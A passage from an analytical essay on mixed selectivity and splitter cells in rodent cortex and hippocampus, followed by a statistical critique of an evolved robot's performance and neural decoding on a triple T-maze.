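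Theory also gives a reason to expect nonlinear mixing in the retrosplenial cortex, which connects with much of the brain's navigation system. *Neural responses in retrosplenial cortex associated with environmental alterations* describes models in which this area uses head direction to convert the animal's own view of the boundaries around it into a map that stays fixed as the animal turns. Suppose a rat faces either north or south and has a wall either ahead or behind. The wall is to the north if the rat faces north with the wall ahead, or faces south with the wall behind. This is the complement of exclusive-or, which a linear readout can't compute from pure neurons. A circuit that performs this conversion therefore needs nonlinear mixing somewhere, though not necessarily in the retrosplenial cortex. The area's function is still in dispute, as Mitchell, Czajkowski and colleagues (2018) explain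 in *Retrosplenial cortex and its role in spatial cognition*.

### Do neurons fall into categories?

Some neuroscientists doubt that higher brain areas mix variables as freely as the monkey recordings suggest. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated 2023 conference session on the question. Supporters of specialisation pointed to studies like Hirokawa and colleagues (2019), which reported rat prefrontal neurons with specialised responses to decision variables such as confidence and reward.

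A neuron is pure or mixed depending on its own responses, while a population is categorical if its neurons fall into groups with similar responses. A population can therefore be both mixed and categorical. For example, it could consist of four groups of neurons, each of which fires for one combination of remembered colour and current view in the maze used by Kira and colleagues. Grouping does limit dimensionality, however. If all the neurons in a group respond identically, the group acts as one large neuron, so a population with k groups can't span more than k axes.

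Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, found strong evidence for groups in 20,000 neurons from one frontal area of mice making decisions by touch. The same typical response profiles recurred across mice, and distinct populations coded for the stimulus, the choice and the action. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* also found organised responses in medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. It described each neuron by 16 numbers and compared the distribution of the resulting points with one generated by random mixing. Both areas differed from random mixing (p < 0.001).

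A survey of the mouse cortex produced mostly opposite results. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions, recorded while mice turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen. They used regression to give each neuron eight numbers describing how strongly it responded to variables such as the stimulus's side, the mouse's choice, the reward and the movement of the whiskers. The neurons in each region could then be treated as a cloud of points in eight dimensions.

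An algorithm then sorted the points into clusters and scored how well separated the clusters were. Such an algorithm finds clusters in any data, so Posani and colleagues repeated the procedure on artificial points with no real groups, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. Only three regions had significantly better separated clusters than the artificial data: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary somatosensory area, which handles touch. Even in these regions, the clusters typically depended on a mixture of sensory, movement and cognitive variables. Clustering weakened from the sensory regions to the more cognitive ones (Spearman correlation −0.63).

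*Nature* published the final version in 2026. "We're not saying that there are no specialized neurons," Fusi, one of the paper's senior authors, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, but he calls them exceptions. Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings but did not work on the analysis, told The Transmitter that a brain with less structure is easier to build because its connections need less precise targeting. This agrees with the theoretical finding that random wiring easily produces mixed selectivity.

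### What decides the answer

Part of the disagreement comes from sample size. The survey averaged about 320 neurons per region before Posani and colleagues excluded those that the task variables explained poorly, and they tested regions with as few as 50 left. Yang and colleagues had 20,000 neurons from a single area. A region without significant clustering may contain groups that a larger sample would reveal. When Posani and colleagues pooled regions that had each failed the clustering test, clusters appeared in some of the pools. They attribute this to differences between regions, which is plausible, but the larger samples would also have made weak clusters easier to detect. The pooled prefrontal regions still showed no significant clustering, so sample size probably isn't the whole explanation.

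The reverse problem affects large samples, where even a slight departure from a Gaussian cloud becomes statistically significant. The departure may also come from a few unusually responsive neurons far from the centre rather than from separate groups. A p-value therefore has to come with a measure of how separate the groups are, and ideally with evidence that the same groups recur in other animals, as they did for Yang and colleagues.

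The choice of neurons also affects the result. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* tests a network for categorical coding using only responses in which one variable explains at least 50% of the variance. It then lowers the threshold to 0.5% to look for mixed selectivity, and concludes that the network uses both strategies. An experimenter who applied only the first threshold would miss most of the weakly tuned neurons. Recording methods can also leave neurons out. Liam Paninski, another senior author of the survey, told The Transmitter that researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can overlook quieter neurons that respond to a range of stimuli.

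Finally, the result can depend on which variables the experimenter included. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) address this in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* by clustering the neurons twice, once without reference to any variables and once according to the variables they encode. If the two groupings agree much more than expected by chance, the categories are probably real and the experimenter has probably identified the right variables.

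Measures of dimensionality can disagree, so dimensionality alone doesn't settle the question. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², measures how evenly a population's variance spreads over its axes, where each λ is the variance along one axis. Posani and colleagues found that this ratio was lower in regions with stronger clustering. But shattering dimensionality, which depends on how well a linear readout can separate the conditions, was above 90% of its maximum in every region, including the three categorical ones. An axis with little variance barely changes the participation ratio but can still let a readout separate more conditions, as in the theoretical example where one corner is pushed slightly out of the plane. The published title replaced "always high-dimensional" with the more precise "highly separable".

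### A standard for claims of mixed selectivity

The two-object experiment combined three kinds of evidence, and together they make a reasonable standard for other claims, including claims about evolved networks.

1. **Interactions in single neurons.** Each neuron needs a test for an interaction, on a stated scale, with a correction for the number of tests. At a threshold of 5%, about 12 of 237 purely selective neurons would pass by chance. The size of the interaction matters too, especially in a simulated network without noise, where an interaction of any size at all is real and a p-value means little.
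2. **Dimensionality above that of a pure population.** The comparison should use simulated pure neurons with the same noise and the same conditions. In a noiseless network, the slightest curvature in the units' responses can make every labelling possible, so the experimenter has to add a realistic amount of noise before counting.
3. **A link to errors.** The nonlinear part of the responses should weaken on error trials even when the remembered information is intact. In a maze, the comparison has to stop before the correct and incorrect routes diverge, since after that the robot's sensors receive different inputs and its network would differ for that reason alone.

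## Rodent neurons that signal the path taken or the path ahead

When a rat alternates between the arms of a T-maze, the splitter cells in its hippocampus may signal the arm it has just left or the one it is about to enter. Most are place cells, so splitting is usually conjunctive coding. Zou and colleagues looked for the same kind of activity in their evolved robot.

Two groups reported splitter cells in 2000. Wood and colleagues used a T-maze whose arms led back to the base of the stem, so that the rat ran in a figure of eight. Of the place cells active on the stem, 94% fired differently on left-turn and right-turn trials. But a rat about to turn left may already be running closer to the left wall, and place cells respond to small differences in position, heading and speed. After a statistical correction for these, the figure fell to 67%. Frank and colleagues, using a W-shaped maze and their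 own controls, found that 16% of cells signalled where the rat had come from and only 3% where it was going. Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer (2023), in *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*, review two decades of such experiments and put the typical share of splitter cells at 10% to 60% of the place cells active on the shared stretch. The range is partly due to differences in method, since some studies don't correct for movement at all.

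Alternation also makes it hard to tell memory from planning. A rat that alternates correctly always goes right after coming from the left, so a memory of the left arm and a plan to enter the right one predict the same firing except on errors, which well-trained rats rarely make. Ferbinteanu and Shapiro (2003) avoided this problem with a plus-shaped maze, where rats started in the north or south arm and ran to the east or west arm. On the south arm, rats heading east and rats heading west have the same past, so a difference in firing is a prospective code. On the east arm, rats from the north and south have the same destination but different pasts, so a difference in firing is a retrospective code. The study found both codes. Across studies of CA1, retrospective cells are on average more than twice as common as prospective ones, although a hippocampal model that drove a robot predicted that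 prospective cells would be more common.

### Five readings of one signal

A cell that passes these tests could still be signalling any of several things. The table shows the value each would take on the plus maze's four journeys.

| What the cell might signal | North to east | South to east | North to west | South to west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past route | from north | from south | from north | from south |
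| Coming route | N–E | S–E | N–W | S–W |
| Destination | east | east | west | west |
| Task state | food in east | food in east | food in west | food in west |
| Next turn | left | right | right | left |

A task state is a label for how the task currently works, such as which arm holds the food. The label can be arbitrary and need not contain spatial information. A cell that fires only on the south arm can distinguish only the two journeys that start there, and the last four rows all differ between those journeys. Both journeys that end on the east arm have the same destination and task state, so a retrospective cell there can't be signalling either of these, but it could be signalling the turn the rat has just made rather than where it came from. The next turn is the exclusive-or of start arm and destination, so a circuit that computes it from those two needs nonlinear mixing somewhere.

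When Ferbinteanu and Shapiro's rats took a detour, the firing of the retrospective cells still depended on the arm they had started from, so these cells seem to signal where a journey began more than the exact path. To separate a memory from a plan, Sonneborn, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent subregional information processing in mouse prefrontal cortex during working memory*, hid the correct choice until after the delay. A mouse poked its nose into a lit port on the left or right of a box's front wall, then held it in a port at the back for five seconds. The original port then lit up again together with one of the two other front ports, and the mouse had to choose the new one. For most of the delay, 8–9% of the 354 neurons recorded in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex signalled the original port. The mouse could not have been planning an exact choice, but after a left port the correct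 choice was always further to the right, so a vague plan to head right could have produced the same signal.

Testing whether a cell signals a route or its destination requires two routes to the same place. Grieves, Wood and Dudchenko (2016), in *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, built a maze in which a stem led to a fork and each branch forked again. The four routes ended in three boxes, because the two inner routes met in the central one. Food stayed in one box for at least 11 trials at a time, and when it was in the central box, a transparent barrier blocked one of the inner routes. A cell that signals the destination should fire similarly on both inner routes.

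In recordings from eight rats, 48 cells in the start box and stem fitted either a route pattern or a destination pattern. Of these, 46 singled out one route and two fired alike on both inner routes. Grieves and colleagues report this as 95.8% route coding, but 15 of the 46 cells preferred an outer route, where route and destination coincide. Excluding those 15 leaves 33 cells, of which 31 (94%) signalled the route. Place cells fired similarly inside the central box whichever way the rat had come, so the rats did treat it as a single place. The barrier may have encouraged the rats to think in terms of routes, but when they trained other rats without it, most came to favour one inner route, which left little to compare.

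The same maze can also test whether cells signal only the next turn. Two of the routes begin with a left turn at the first fork, so a cell that signalled only that turn would fire alike on both. None of the 46 route cells did, but the classification had no category for cells that followed the first turn alone, so the result doesn't rule them out. Ainge and colleagues (2007) also found firing that distinguished left-then-left from left-then-right in a maze with two successive forks. What the cells signal can change as an animal learns. Duvelle and colleagues describe rats that had to choose between two objects, with the correct one depending on the location. At first the rats wrongly followed a fixed response, and their splitter cells signalled the coming response. Once the rats had learned the task, the cells signalled the object in its location, regardless of the response needed to reach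 it.

Task state is harder to isolate. In Grieves and colleagues' maze, only one route led to food in each block of trials, so grouping trials by block would be the same as grouping them by route. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, kept the path constant. Their rats ran back and forth along a two-metre track with ten water wells. Both end wells and one middle well gave water, and the rewarded middle well changed for the second of three blocks.

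A decoder trained on all the blocks located the rats as accurately as decoders trained on single blocks, with errors of about 12.6 cm for both. But about 40% of the cells that kept their place fields changed their firing rates when the middle well changed. Population activity separated the two arrangements of wells along an axis nearly perpendicular to the axes for position. Activity in the third block, which restored the original wells, was closer to the first block than to the second, so slow drift doesn't explain the difference. The signal also persisted while the rats stood licking at a well, which would not be expected if it encoded the next turn. Golipour and colleagues call it a "goal state", but it represents the set of wells, not the well the rat is heading to.

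A rat's route may still affect CA1 firing more than task state does. *Hierarchical organization of context in the hippocampal episodic code* compared journeys that rats made from memory with journeys they made by following visual cues. It reports that different journeys changed both where and how strongly CA1 cells fired, while different task demands mainly changed how strongly they fired.

Duvelle and colleagues conclude that splitter cells can distinguish routes even when the destination is the same, but that nobody has yet established how much route, task state and next turn each contribute. They suggest comparing population activity across many routes. If the cells encode arbitrary labels, activity should differ equally between all pairs of routes. If they encode routes, activity should be more similar for routes that share more segments, and if they encode destinations, it should be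 more similar for routes that end near each other. The comparison is complicated by the hippocampus, which seems to make its activity patterns for very similar routes more distinct. The method would also suit artificial agents, whose internal signals are ambiguous in the same way.

### Silencing parts of the circuit

The thalamic nucleus reuniens connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. Griffin (2015), in *Role of the thalamic nucleus reuniens in mediating interactions…*, describes it as critical for a variety of working-memory tasks. Ito and colleagues lesioned it in rats that alternated in a maze. According to *Trajectory-modulated hippocampal neurons persist throughout memory-guided navigation* (Kinsky, Mau et al., 2020), the lesions eliminated prospective splitting in CA1 but spared retrospective splitting, and the rats alternated as well as before. Inactivating CA3, which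 sends signals to CA1, disrupted retrospective splitting, but its effect on prospective splitting is unknown. Lesions of the medial entorhinal cortex did not affect splitting in CA1, even though *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths* reports cells there that carry information about the path taken. Prospective and retrospective splitting therefore depend at least partly on different inputs.

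Golipour and colleagues silenced the reuniens with light in four rats. The accuracy of decoding the arrangement of wells from 150 CA1 cells fell from 72.8% to 65.6%, while the code for position was unaffected. The rats' own accuracy did not change significantly, but this is weak evidence about what the signal is for, since rats can perform tasks on this track without a hippocampus.

Babl and Sigurdsson (2025), in *The dorsal and ventral hippocampus contribute differentially to spatial working memory*, silenced the hippocampus while mice did a task in a T-maze. In the sample phase, a door blocked one arm and the mouse collected a reward in the other. After a forced 15-second delay in the start box, the mouse had to enter the arm that had been blocked, which was the choice phase. Light silenced the dorsal hippocampus in 15 mice and the ventral hippocampus in eight, on half the trials and in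 one phase at a time. Seven control mice received the light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to it.

Babl and Sigurdsson found that silencing the dorsal hippocampus during the sample or choice phase impaired the mice's choices. Silencing the ventral hippocampus only during the sample phase did so, and silencing either region during the delay had no effect. They also recorded from the prefrontal cortex, where some neurons fired more for one arm than for the other. Only ventral silencing in the sample phase weakened this "goal" coding. Dorsal silencing in that phase left it intact but still caused errors, so preserving the prefrontal signal was not enough for good memory. They tested the effect on goal coding separately for each region, which is weaker evidence of a difference between the regions than a direct comparison would be.

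In the sample phase, the door determined which arm the mouse entered. A decoder could identify the arm while the mouse was in it and on the way back, so the "goal" signal could be a record of the arm the mouse was visiting or had just left rather than a plan.

### Performance, memory and habit

If splitter cells guide an animal's choices, their signal should be clearer when the animal performs better. Kinsky and colleagues tested this by imaging neurons in four mice learning and then practising continuous alternation. In sessions where the mice performed better, cells active on the stem tended to fire more consistently on their preferred type of trial (correlation 0.47) and to differ more between left and right trials (0.26). These correlations account for only about 22% and 7% of the variation in performance. The accuracy of a decoder that predicted the turn from the whole population did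 not correlate significantly with performance. Splitting also tends to increase with practice, so experience could have improved the signal and the performance separately.

Splitter cells may well inform some choices, but animals can choose correctly when the signal is weak or wrong. In one delayed task that Duvelle and colleagues describe, hippocampal activity during the delay sometimes matched the wrong type of trial, and the rat then tended to enter the wrong arm. Catanese and colleagues (2012) sometimes used a cue late on the stem to show rats which arm to take. The rats followed it, but their splitter cells kept signalling the other arm until after the decision. *Early Spatial and Contextual Coding Deficits in Hippocampal CA1 Precede Performance Decline* reports that splitter coding is already weaker in young mice used to model Alzheimer's disease, before their performance drops.

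One reason may be that plain alternation becomes a habit. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal representation of working memory in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats*, point out that without a forced delay, a rat may learn to run automatically from one side to the other. It could treat the figure of eight as one long sequence of movements, with the left loop leading straight into the right. Such a rat still beats the memoryless baseline, but it may keep track only of its place in the sequence, perhaps through its posture or momentum, without recalling which arm it last visited.

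To prevent this, they held rats in the start box of a Y-maze for six seconds between trials. With this delay, inactivating the medial prefrontal cortex severely impaired alternation. Of 259 prefrontal cells that changed their firing during the delay, 47 fired differently on left and right trials, each for only part of the delay. This task can't show whether those cells signalled the last arm visited or the next one.

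Delay also changes the role of the hippocampus. Ainge and colleagues showed in another experiment that rats can alternate continuously without a working hippocampus, but need it if they have to wait at the base of the stem. Yet splitter cells made up 41–44% of cells on the stem in the continuous task and only 4–15% in the delayed task, although 32% of cells split during the delay itself. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may carry the information across the delay, after which another region guides the choice. Kinsky and colleagues caution that other regions may compensate after a lasting lesion, so an intact hippocampus could still contribute to continuous alternation. *The choice-wide behavioral association study* compared sequences of up to six arm choices in rats with and without hippocampal lesions and identified a strategy that depends on the hippocampus, a difference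 that an overall alternation score could miss.

It is still unclear where the memory is held during the delay. *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state* describes recordings from CA1 during delays of 10 and 30 seconds, some of which the rats spent running. Only 4.7–5.7% of cells distinguished left-turn from right-turn trials, about as many as expected by chance. Babl and Sigurdsson raise the possibility that temporary changes in synaptic strength store the information without sustained firing. A recurrent controller whose weights stay fixed during a trial can't store information this way, so any memory inside the network must be in its units' activity.

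### A fading trace or an inferred state

One of the two main explanations of how splitter cells arise is the temporal context model, in which the hippocampus combines the current place with a fading trace of recent events. If the trace fades with time constant τ, a fraction e^(−t/τ) remains after t seconds. With τ = 3 seconds, 72% remains one second after the rat leaves the arm, 19% after five seconds, and less than 1% after a 15-second delay. Retrospective splitting should therefore be strongest at the start of the stem and mostly disappear from it after a delay. Several experiments have found this decline along the stem, and the results of Ainge and colleagues fit the prediction about delays.

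Prospective splitting also requires learning. In the successor representation, a closely related model, activity reflects how likely the animal is to visit each place next. A rat that alternates perfectly goes left on half its trials, so being on the stem predicts each arm with probability 0.5, and no cell splits. If the representation also includes the arm the rat came from, coming from the right predicts the left arm with probability 1. The prospective code then depends on the retrospective one, which could explain why reuniens lesions remove only the prospective code.

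The trace model does not easily explain why splitting depends on training. A trace should exist from the first trial, whether or not the task requires it, but retrospective splitting increases with practice. Berke, Breck and Eichenbaum (2009) found essentially no splitter cells on a plus maze where a light marked the correct arm. When Ferbinteanu and colleagues trained rats on both a cued task and a memory task, 40% of cells were retrospective splitters in each task.

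The other explanation is that the animal infers a hidden state, which it can't observe directly but which determines the outcomes of its actions. Alternation has two such states, "food on the left" and "food on the right", and the state changes when the rat collects the food. This explains the effects of training more easily, because an animal has reason to learn only states that help it predict outcomes, and abrupt changes encourage it to create new ones. In one experiment, rats first ran laps with a barrier across one arm and then began to alternate, and about 68% of the place cells on the stem were splitters.

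Ito and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning*, built a model of this kind. When the simulated animal's predictions fail, it can create a second internal state for the same place, and splitter cells emerge as it learns to alternate. They argue that a fixed-length trace works poorly when the required amount of history is unknown or changes, for instance when the number of laps needed for a reward increases. The simulated agents in *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* combine inferred contexts with successor representations and also develop activity resembling that of splitter cells.

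A hidden state that switches at the food site should separate left and right trials equally well all along the stem, so this account doesn't explain the gradients. It also doesn't readily explain why retrospective cells outnumber prospective ones on the plus maze, where the start arm no longer matters once the rat has reached its destination. One could add the start arm to the state, but the account is hard to refute if the state can include anything needed to fit the data.

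Golipour and colleagues favour the hidden-state account because their signal for the arrangement of wells stayed largely stable along the track, which is good evidence against a trace that fades within a single run. But a slower trace of which wells had recently given water could also stay stable, and the signal did take one or two trials (four to eight runs) to switch after the wells changed. Duvelle and colleagues propose lengthening the shared stretch of a maze. With a fading trace, retrospective splitting should then be concentrated at the start of that stretch and prospective splitting near its end, whereas with a hidden state, splitting should be even throughout.

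## The robot evolved to solve the rats' triple T-maze

Zou and colleagues took their task from the rat experiments of Olson and colleagues. The animal leaves a home position along a corridor and turns left or right at a junction. Each side has a second junction, which makes four routes with a hidden reward on each. After every reward, the animal returns home and sets out again. Each route gives its reward only once, so the best plan is to take each route once.

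The robot was a simulated e-puck, a two-wheeled machine 7.4 cm wide, in a maze of 1.6 by 1.25 metres. Once it reached a junction, a door closed behind it to prevent backtracking. Another door, above the reward, forced it to take the nearer of two return corridors. A trial lasted at most 5,000 steps of 64 milliseconds, or 320 seconds. A built-in routine pushed the robot away from walls when it came very close, so wall avoidance didn't have to evolve.

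The robot could not sense the rewards, which existed only in the scoring. Unlike a rat, which notices when an arm is empty, it received no signal when it collected a reward. To avoid repeating a visit, it had to keep some trace of where it had gone.

### The network and its evolution

The network had 91 inputs: eight proximity sensors, three accelerometer readings and the 80 pixels of a small greyscale camera. They fed 50 recurrent units, which drove the two wheels. In the notation used earlier, each unit i followed the rule

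rᵢ(t) = 0.99 · tanh( Σₖ Uᵢₖ xₖ(t) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ(t−1) ) + 0.01 · rᵢ(t−1)

The first sum runs over the sensors and the second over the other recurrent units. The last term carries over 1% of the unit's own activity from the previous step, so only 0.01% remains after two steps, far too little to serve as a memory. The best robots in training completed the task in under 3,500 steps, or about 56 seconds for each of the four trips. Any memory that lasts from one trip to the next must therefore circulate among the units or lie outside the network, for example in the robot's position.

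The rule also leaves out connections from a unit to itself, so a unit can't hold a bit by exciting itself. But two units can hold one by exciting each other. If each does so with a weight of 2, both can stay at about 0.96 or both at about −0.96. The network could therefore remember, provided that evolution found such a loop and the 91 changing inputs didn't disturb it.

Evolution set all 7,150 weights together, with 91 × 50 from the sensors, 50 × 50 among the units and 50 × 2 to the wheels. The total includes 50 self-connections that have no effect under the rule above. Each generation had 50 candidates. The best 10% survived unchanged, and the algorithm replaced the rest with offspring that combined two parents and had 6% of their weights mutated. The mutations became smaller as the run went on. Zou and colleagues ran the algorithm five times, for 200 generations each, and kept the best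 robot from each run.

A candidate's fitness was its average over five trials of

fitness = rewards found + share of routes completed − 0.2 × repeats

The second term is the fraction of visits after which the robot got back home. A perfect trial scores 5.

They also tried evolving only the output weights, or the output weights plus either the input or the recurrent weights, leaving the rest random and fixed. None of these did as well as evolving all three sets. This suggests that a random network's fading memory was not enough, although the partly evolved robots may just have driven worse.

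### How well would a robot without memory do?

By the end of each run, the best score so far was close to 5. Zou and colleagues then retested the five winners on 20 new trials each, and the average score was 3.65 ± 0.14 (95% confidence interval). Interpreting this average requires the score expected from a robot with no memory. *The exact null distribution for radial maze statistics* (Gillett, 1994) gives exact chance scores for a similar task, in which an animal visits arms radiating from a centre. The average chance score for the triple T-maze can be derived in a few lines.

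Suppose that a robot picks one of the four routes at random on every trip, and that a trial ends once it has found all four rewards and returned home. It misses any given reward on N trips in a row with probability 0.75^N, so on average it finds

4(1 − 0.75^N)

rewards. In five trips that is 3.05. The trial ends after four trips if they all differ, which happens with probability 4!/4⁴ = 24/256, or 9.4%. Otherwise it lasts for all five, so the average is 4.91 trips. Subtracting the 3.05 successful ones leaves 1.86 repeats, which cost 0.37 points. If the robot always gets home, its score is 3.05 + 1 − 0.37 = 3.68.

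| Trips that fit into a trial | Rewards found | Repeats | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 0.69 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 2.73 | 1.27 | 3.48 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 1.86 | 3.68 |
| 6 | 3.29 | 2.38 | 3.81 |

At 875 steps per trip, the robot can complete five trips in 5,000 steps and start a sixth. If it reaches its sixth reward but runs out of time on the way home, the average is again 3.68, so the evolved robots' 3.65 is about what a robot choosing at random would score.

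The trial lengths are also consistent with random choice. A random chooser would need an average of 4,770 steps at 875 steps per trip, or 4,660 at 800 steps per trip, counting trials that time out as 5,000 steps. The evolved robots took 4,644 ± 169 steps.

Some of the assumptions could be wrong. If the robots drove more slowly in the tests than in training and made only four trips, the baseline would be 3.48 and they would have beaten it. They would also have beaten it if the second term of the fitness function was the share of the four routes completed rather than the share of visits, which would make the baseline 3.44 for five trips and 3.63 for six. In either case, the margin would be small compared with the perfect score of 5.

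Random choice is also the best that a memoryless robot can do. A robot that took the same route every time would score 1.2 in five trips, so the evolved robots must have varied their routes. But small differences in how a robot came home could have caused that variation, even if its network had no memory.

### The near-perfect scores in training

The training scores are weaker evidence against this reading than they seem. A random chooser doesn't average nearly 5, but these are the best scores so far in a run that tested 10,000 candidates (50 in each of 200 generations), and picking the best score favors lucky candidates.

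A random chooser with time for five trips scores 5 in 9.4% of trials and 4.8 in another 14.1%. The chance that it scores at least 4.8 in five trials in a row, with at most two repeats among them, is about 0.022%, and its average would then be at least 4.92. Among 10,000 random choosers, we would expect about two to do this. Many early candidates probably couldn't drive well enough to make five trips, but even if only half of the 10,000 could, we would still expect about one to reach that average.

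Luck of this kind disappears on new trials, and the winners' scores did fall from nearly 5 to 3.65. A robot that reliably avoided repeats would have kept its score. One or two of the five may still have been reliably good and the others poor, because 3.65 is an average. Gillett offers an exact test for a single subject in the radial maze, and applying the same method to each robot's trials would settle this.

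The order of the routes is better evidence that the choices weren't random. Zou and colleagues recorded how often each robot went from one route to another and found a different pattern in every robot. Three of the five tended to take route 1 after route 4, and three tended to take it after route 3. However, they report every transition whose probability was above 0.33, where chance is 0.25. With five or six trips in each of 20 trials, a robot would leave each arm roughly 20 times. A robot choosing at random would then exceed 0.33 on a given transition 21% of the time, so some of these patterns could be noise.

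Even a real preference for certain orders does not necessarily reduce repeats. Two of the robots tended to go to route 1 after either of the right-hand routes, 3 and 4. That habit takes a robot to route 1 even if it has already been there.

### Remembering only the last arm

Good performance does not require working memory of which rewards the robot has already visited, contrary to what Zou and colleagues argue. In their example of a perfect trial, the robot took routes 1, 4, 3 and 2 in that order. A robot could produce this sequence with four rules: after 1 take 4, after 4 take 3, after 3 take 2, and after 2 take 1. It would score 5 on every trial, from any starting route, while remembering only the last arm it visited.

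The two kinds of memory differ in size and in how long they must last. Before the fourth reward there are 15 possible sets of visited arms, counting the empty one, so a robot that can take the routes in any order needs log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. A robot that remembers only the last of the four arms needs 2 bits. To choose the fourth route, the first robot must remember an arm it left more than two minutes earlier, while the second must remember only the trip that has just ended.

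The maze supplies one of those 2 bits. Because the doors sent the robot home by the nearer corridor, it always returned from the left after routes 1 and 2 and from the right after routes 3 and 4. If it entered the home stretch at a slightly different angle from each side, it could use that angle to choose its next turn, much as Carvalho and Nolfi's robots used their position in the corridor. A robot that alternated sides and took its second turn at random would average 3.95 in five trips and 4.13 in six, better than the evolved robots, without storing anything in its network. Zou and colleagues did not see their robots alternate between sides.

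Rats do alternate. In *Equivalence in Equivalent Places*, Johnson (2022), who also worked on the robot study, gave rats the same task with four rewards. They earned a reward on 84% of trips and completed 56% of their blocks of four without an error. A random chooser would complete 9.4% of blocks without an error and, if each block lasts until it has found all four rewards, earn a reward on 48% of trips. After four more routes opened, the rats completed 16% of blocks of eight without an error, compared with 0.24% by chance. The rats clearly carried information from one trip to the next, which nobody has yet shown for the robots.

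The rats' habits were simple, though. With four routes, they switched sides at the first junction 89% of the time, and at the last junction on each side they took the turn they hadn't taken there before 86% of the time. A rat that always followed both habits would repeat a fixed cycle such as 1, 3, 2, 4, in which each arm again determines the next. The rats may also have kept part of the information in their choice of return corridor rather than in memory, since that choice predicted the side they chose next 81% of the time. High scores on this maze are therefore also weak evidence about how much an animal remembers.

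An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of memory by forcing the robot down a particular route. Suppose a robot with the cycle 1, 4, 3, 2 has visited 1 and 4, and a barrier then sends it down route 2. If it remembers the set of visited arms, it should go to 3 next. If it remembers only the last arm, it should go to 1, which it has already visited. The two robots would have scored the same in training, although one seeks unvisited arms and the other follows a sequence.

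### What the activity revealed

Zou and colleagues divided the maze into 110 rectangles, each a little larger than the robot. For each of the five robots, they averaged the activity of the 50 units over 15 trials, separately for each rectangle. In five further trials, they compared the activity at each place with all 110 averages and predicted that the robot was in the rectangle with the closest average.

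The prediction was exactly right for 58% of the rectangles, compared with less than 1% for guessing. The average error was 3.1 rectangles, or about 25 cm. If that average includes the exact predictions, the wrong ones missed by about 7 rectangles, which would be consistent with a network that confuses distant parts of the maze that look alike.

The activity contains information about place, but so does the camera image. With 91 sensor values feeding every unit, even a network with random weights should respond differently in different corridors. Replaying the same sensor readings into a first-generation network, or running the decoder on the sensor readings alone, would show how much evolution added. Without either comparison, we can't rule out that the 58% comes mostly from the sensors.

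Zou and colleagues used the same method to decode the robot's route. In the first corridor, with four routes ahead, the decoder identified the upcoming route 41% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before the second junction, with two routes remaining, it was right 77% of the time on the left side of the maze and 69% on the right. All three results were statistically significant. The researchers interpret them as evidence of a prospective code for where the robot intended to go.

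As with the rats that Wood and colleagues recorded, part of this signal could come from small differences in position and heading before the turn, which the robot's sensors would register. The robot study did not correct for these differences, and the rectangles were large enough to hide small sideways shifts. Drifting towards the coming turn could explain the higher accuracy near the second junction, although the smaller number of options also contributes.

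In the first corridor, the signal could also be a memory of the previous route. If a robot tends to take route 1 after route 4, any trace of route 4 predicts route 1. The decoder would then succeed by detecting which route the robot had just taken, or only the side from which it had returned home.

The test for a retrospective code used the two return corridors. In each, the decoder had to tell which of the two routes on that side the robot had just completed. It was right 47% of the time on the left and 55% on the right, neither significantly different from 50%. Zou and colleagues call this interesting because they assume the robots must have had this information to avoid repeating routes. If the robots repeated routes as often as a random chooser would, they didn't need it.

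The simplest explanation for this negative result is that most of the robots weren't following a fixed cycle. The return corridor already reveals which side the last arm was on, so the robot only has to retain which of the two routes on that side it took. In any fixed cycle, those two routes are followed by different ones. A robot following a cycle must therefore carry this bit down the return corridor, in its network or in its position, but the decoder didn't find it.

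However, the decoder could have missed the bit because it compared patterns by their overall distance, which gives all 50 units equal weight. If two units stored the bit and the other 48 varied for other reasons, that variation would hide the bit, though a classifier trained to weight the units could still find it. A more direct test would be to reset all the units to zero each time the robot reached home. If the score stayed at 3.65, the network's memory was not contributing to it.

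### Scrambling the sensors and the weights

Zou and colleagues also ran six ablations, tests that disable one part of a system to see what depends on it. They shuffled the readings within one type of sensor in three of the tests and one set of weights in the other three, drawing a new shuffle at every time step. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals, and asterisks mark the differences they found significant at p < 0.0017, a threshold that allows for six comparisons.

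| What they shuffled | Fitness | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 ± 0.14 | 4,644 ± 169 |
| Proximity sensors | 3.29 ± 0.16 | 4,774 ± 128 |
| Accelerometer | 3.49 ± 0.16 | 4,640 ± 131 |
| Camera | 3.21 ± 0.17 | 4,785 ± 67 |
| Input weights | 2.93 ± 0.085 | 4,981 ± 16* |
| Recurrent weights | 2.95 ± 0.11* | 4,946 ± 43* |
| Output weights | 2.84 ± 0.10* | 4,978 ± 22* |

They conclude that no single type of sensor had a significant effect but all three sets of weights did, and that the dynamics of the recurrent network were therefore the key to performance.

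The marks don't quite match this. For the input weights, only the number of steps has an asterisk, even though the fitness fell further than it did for the recurrent weights and has a narrower interval. The most likely explanation is a missing asterisk, but the version in Zou's doctoral thesis has the same marks.

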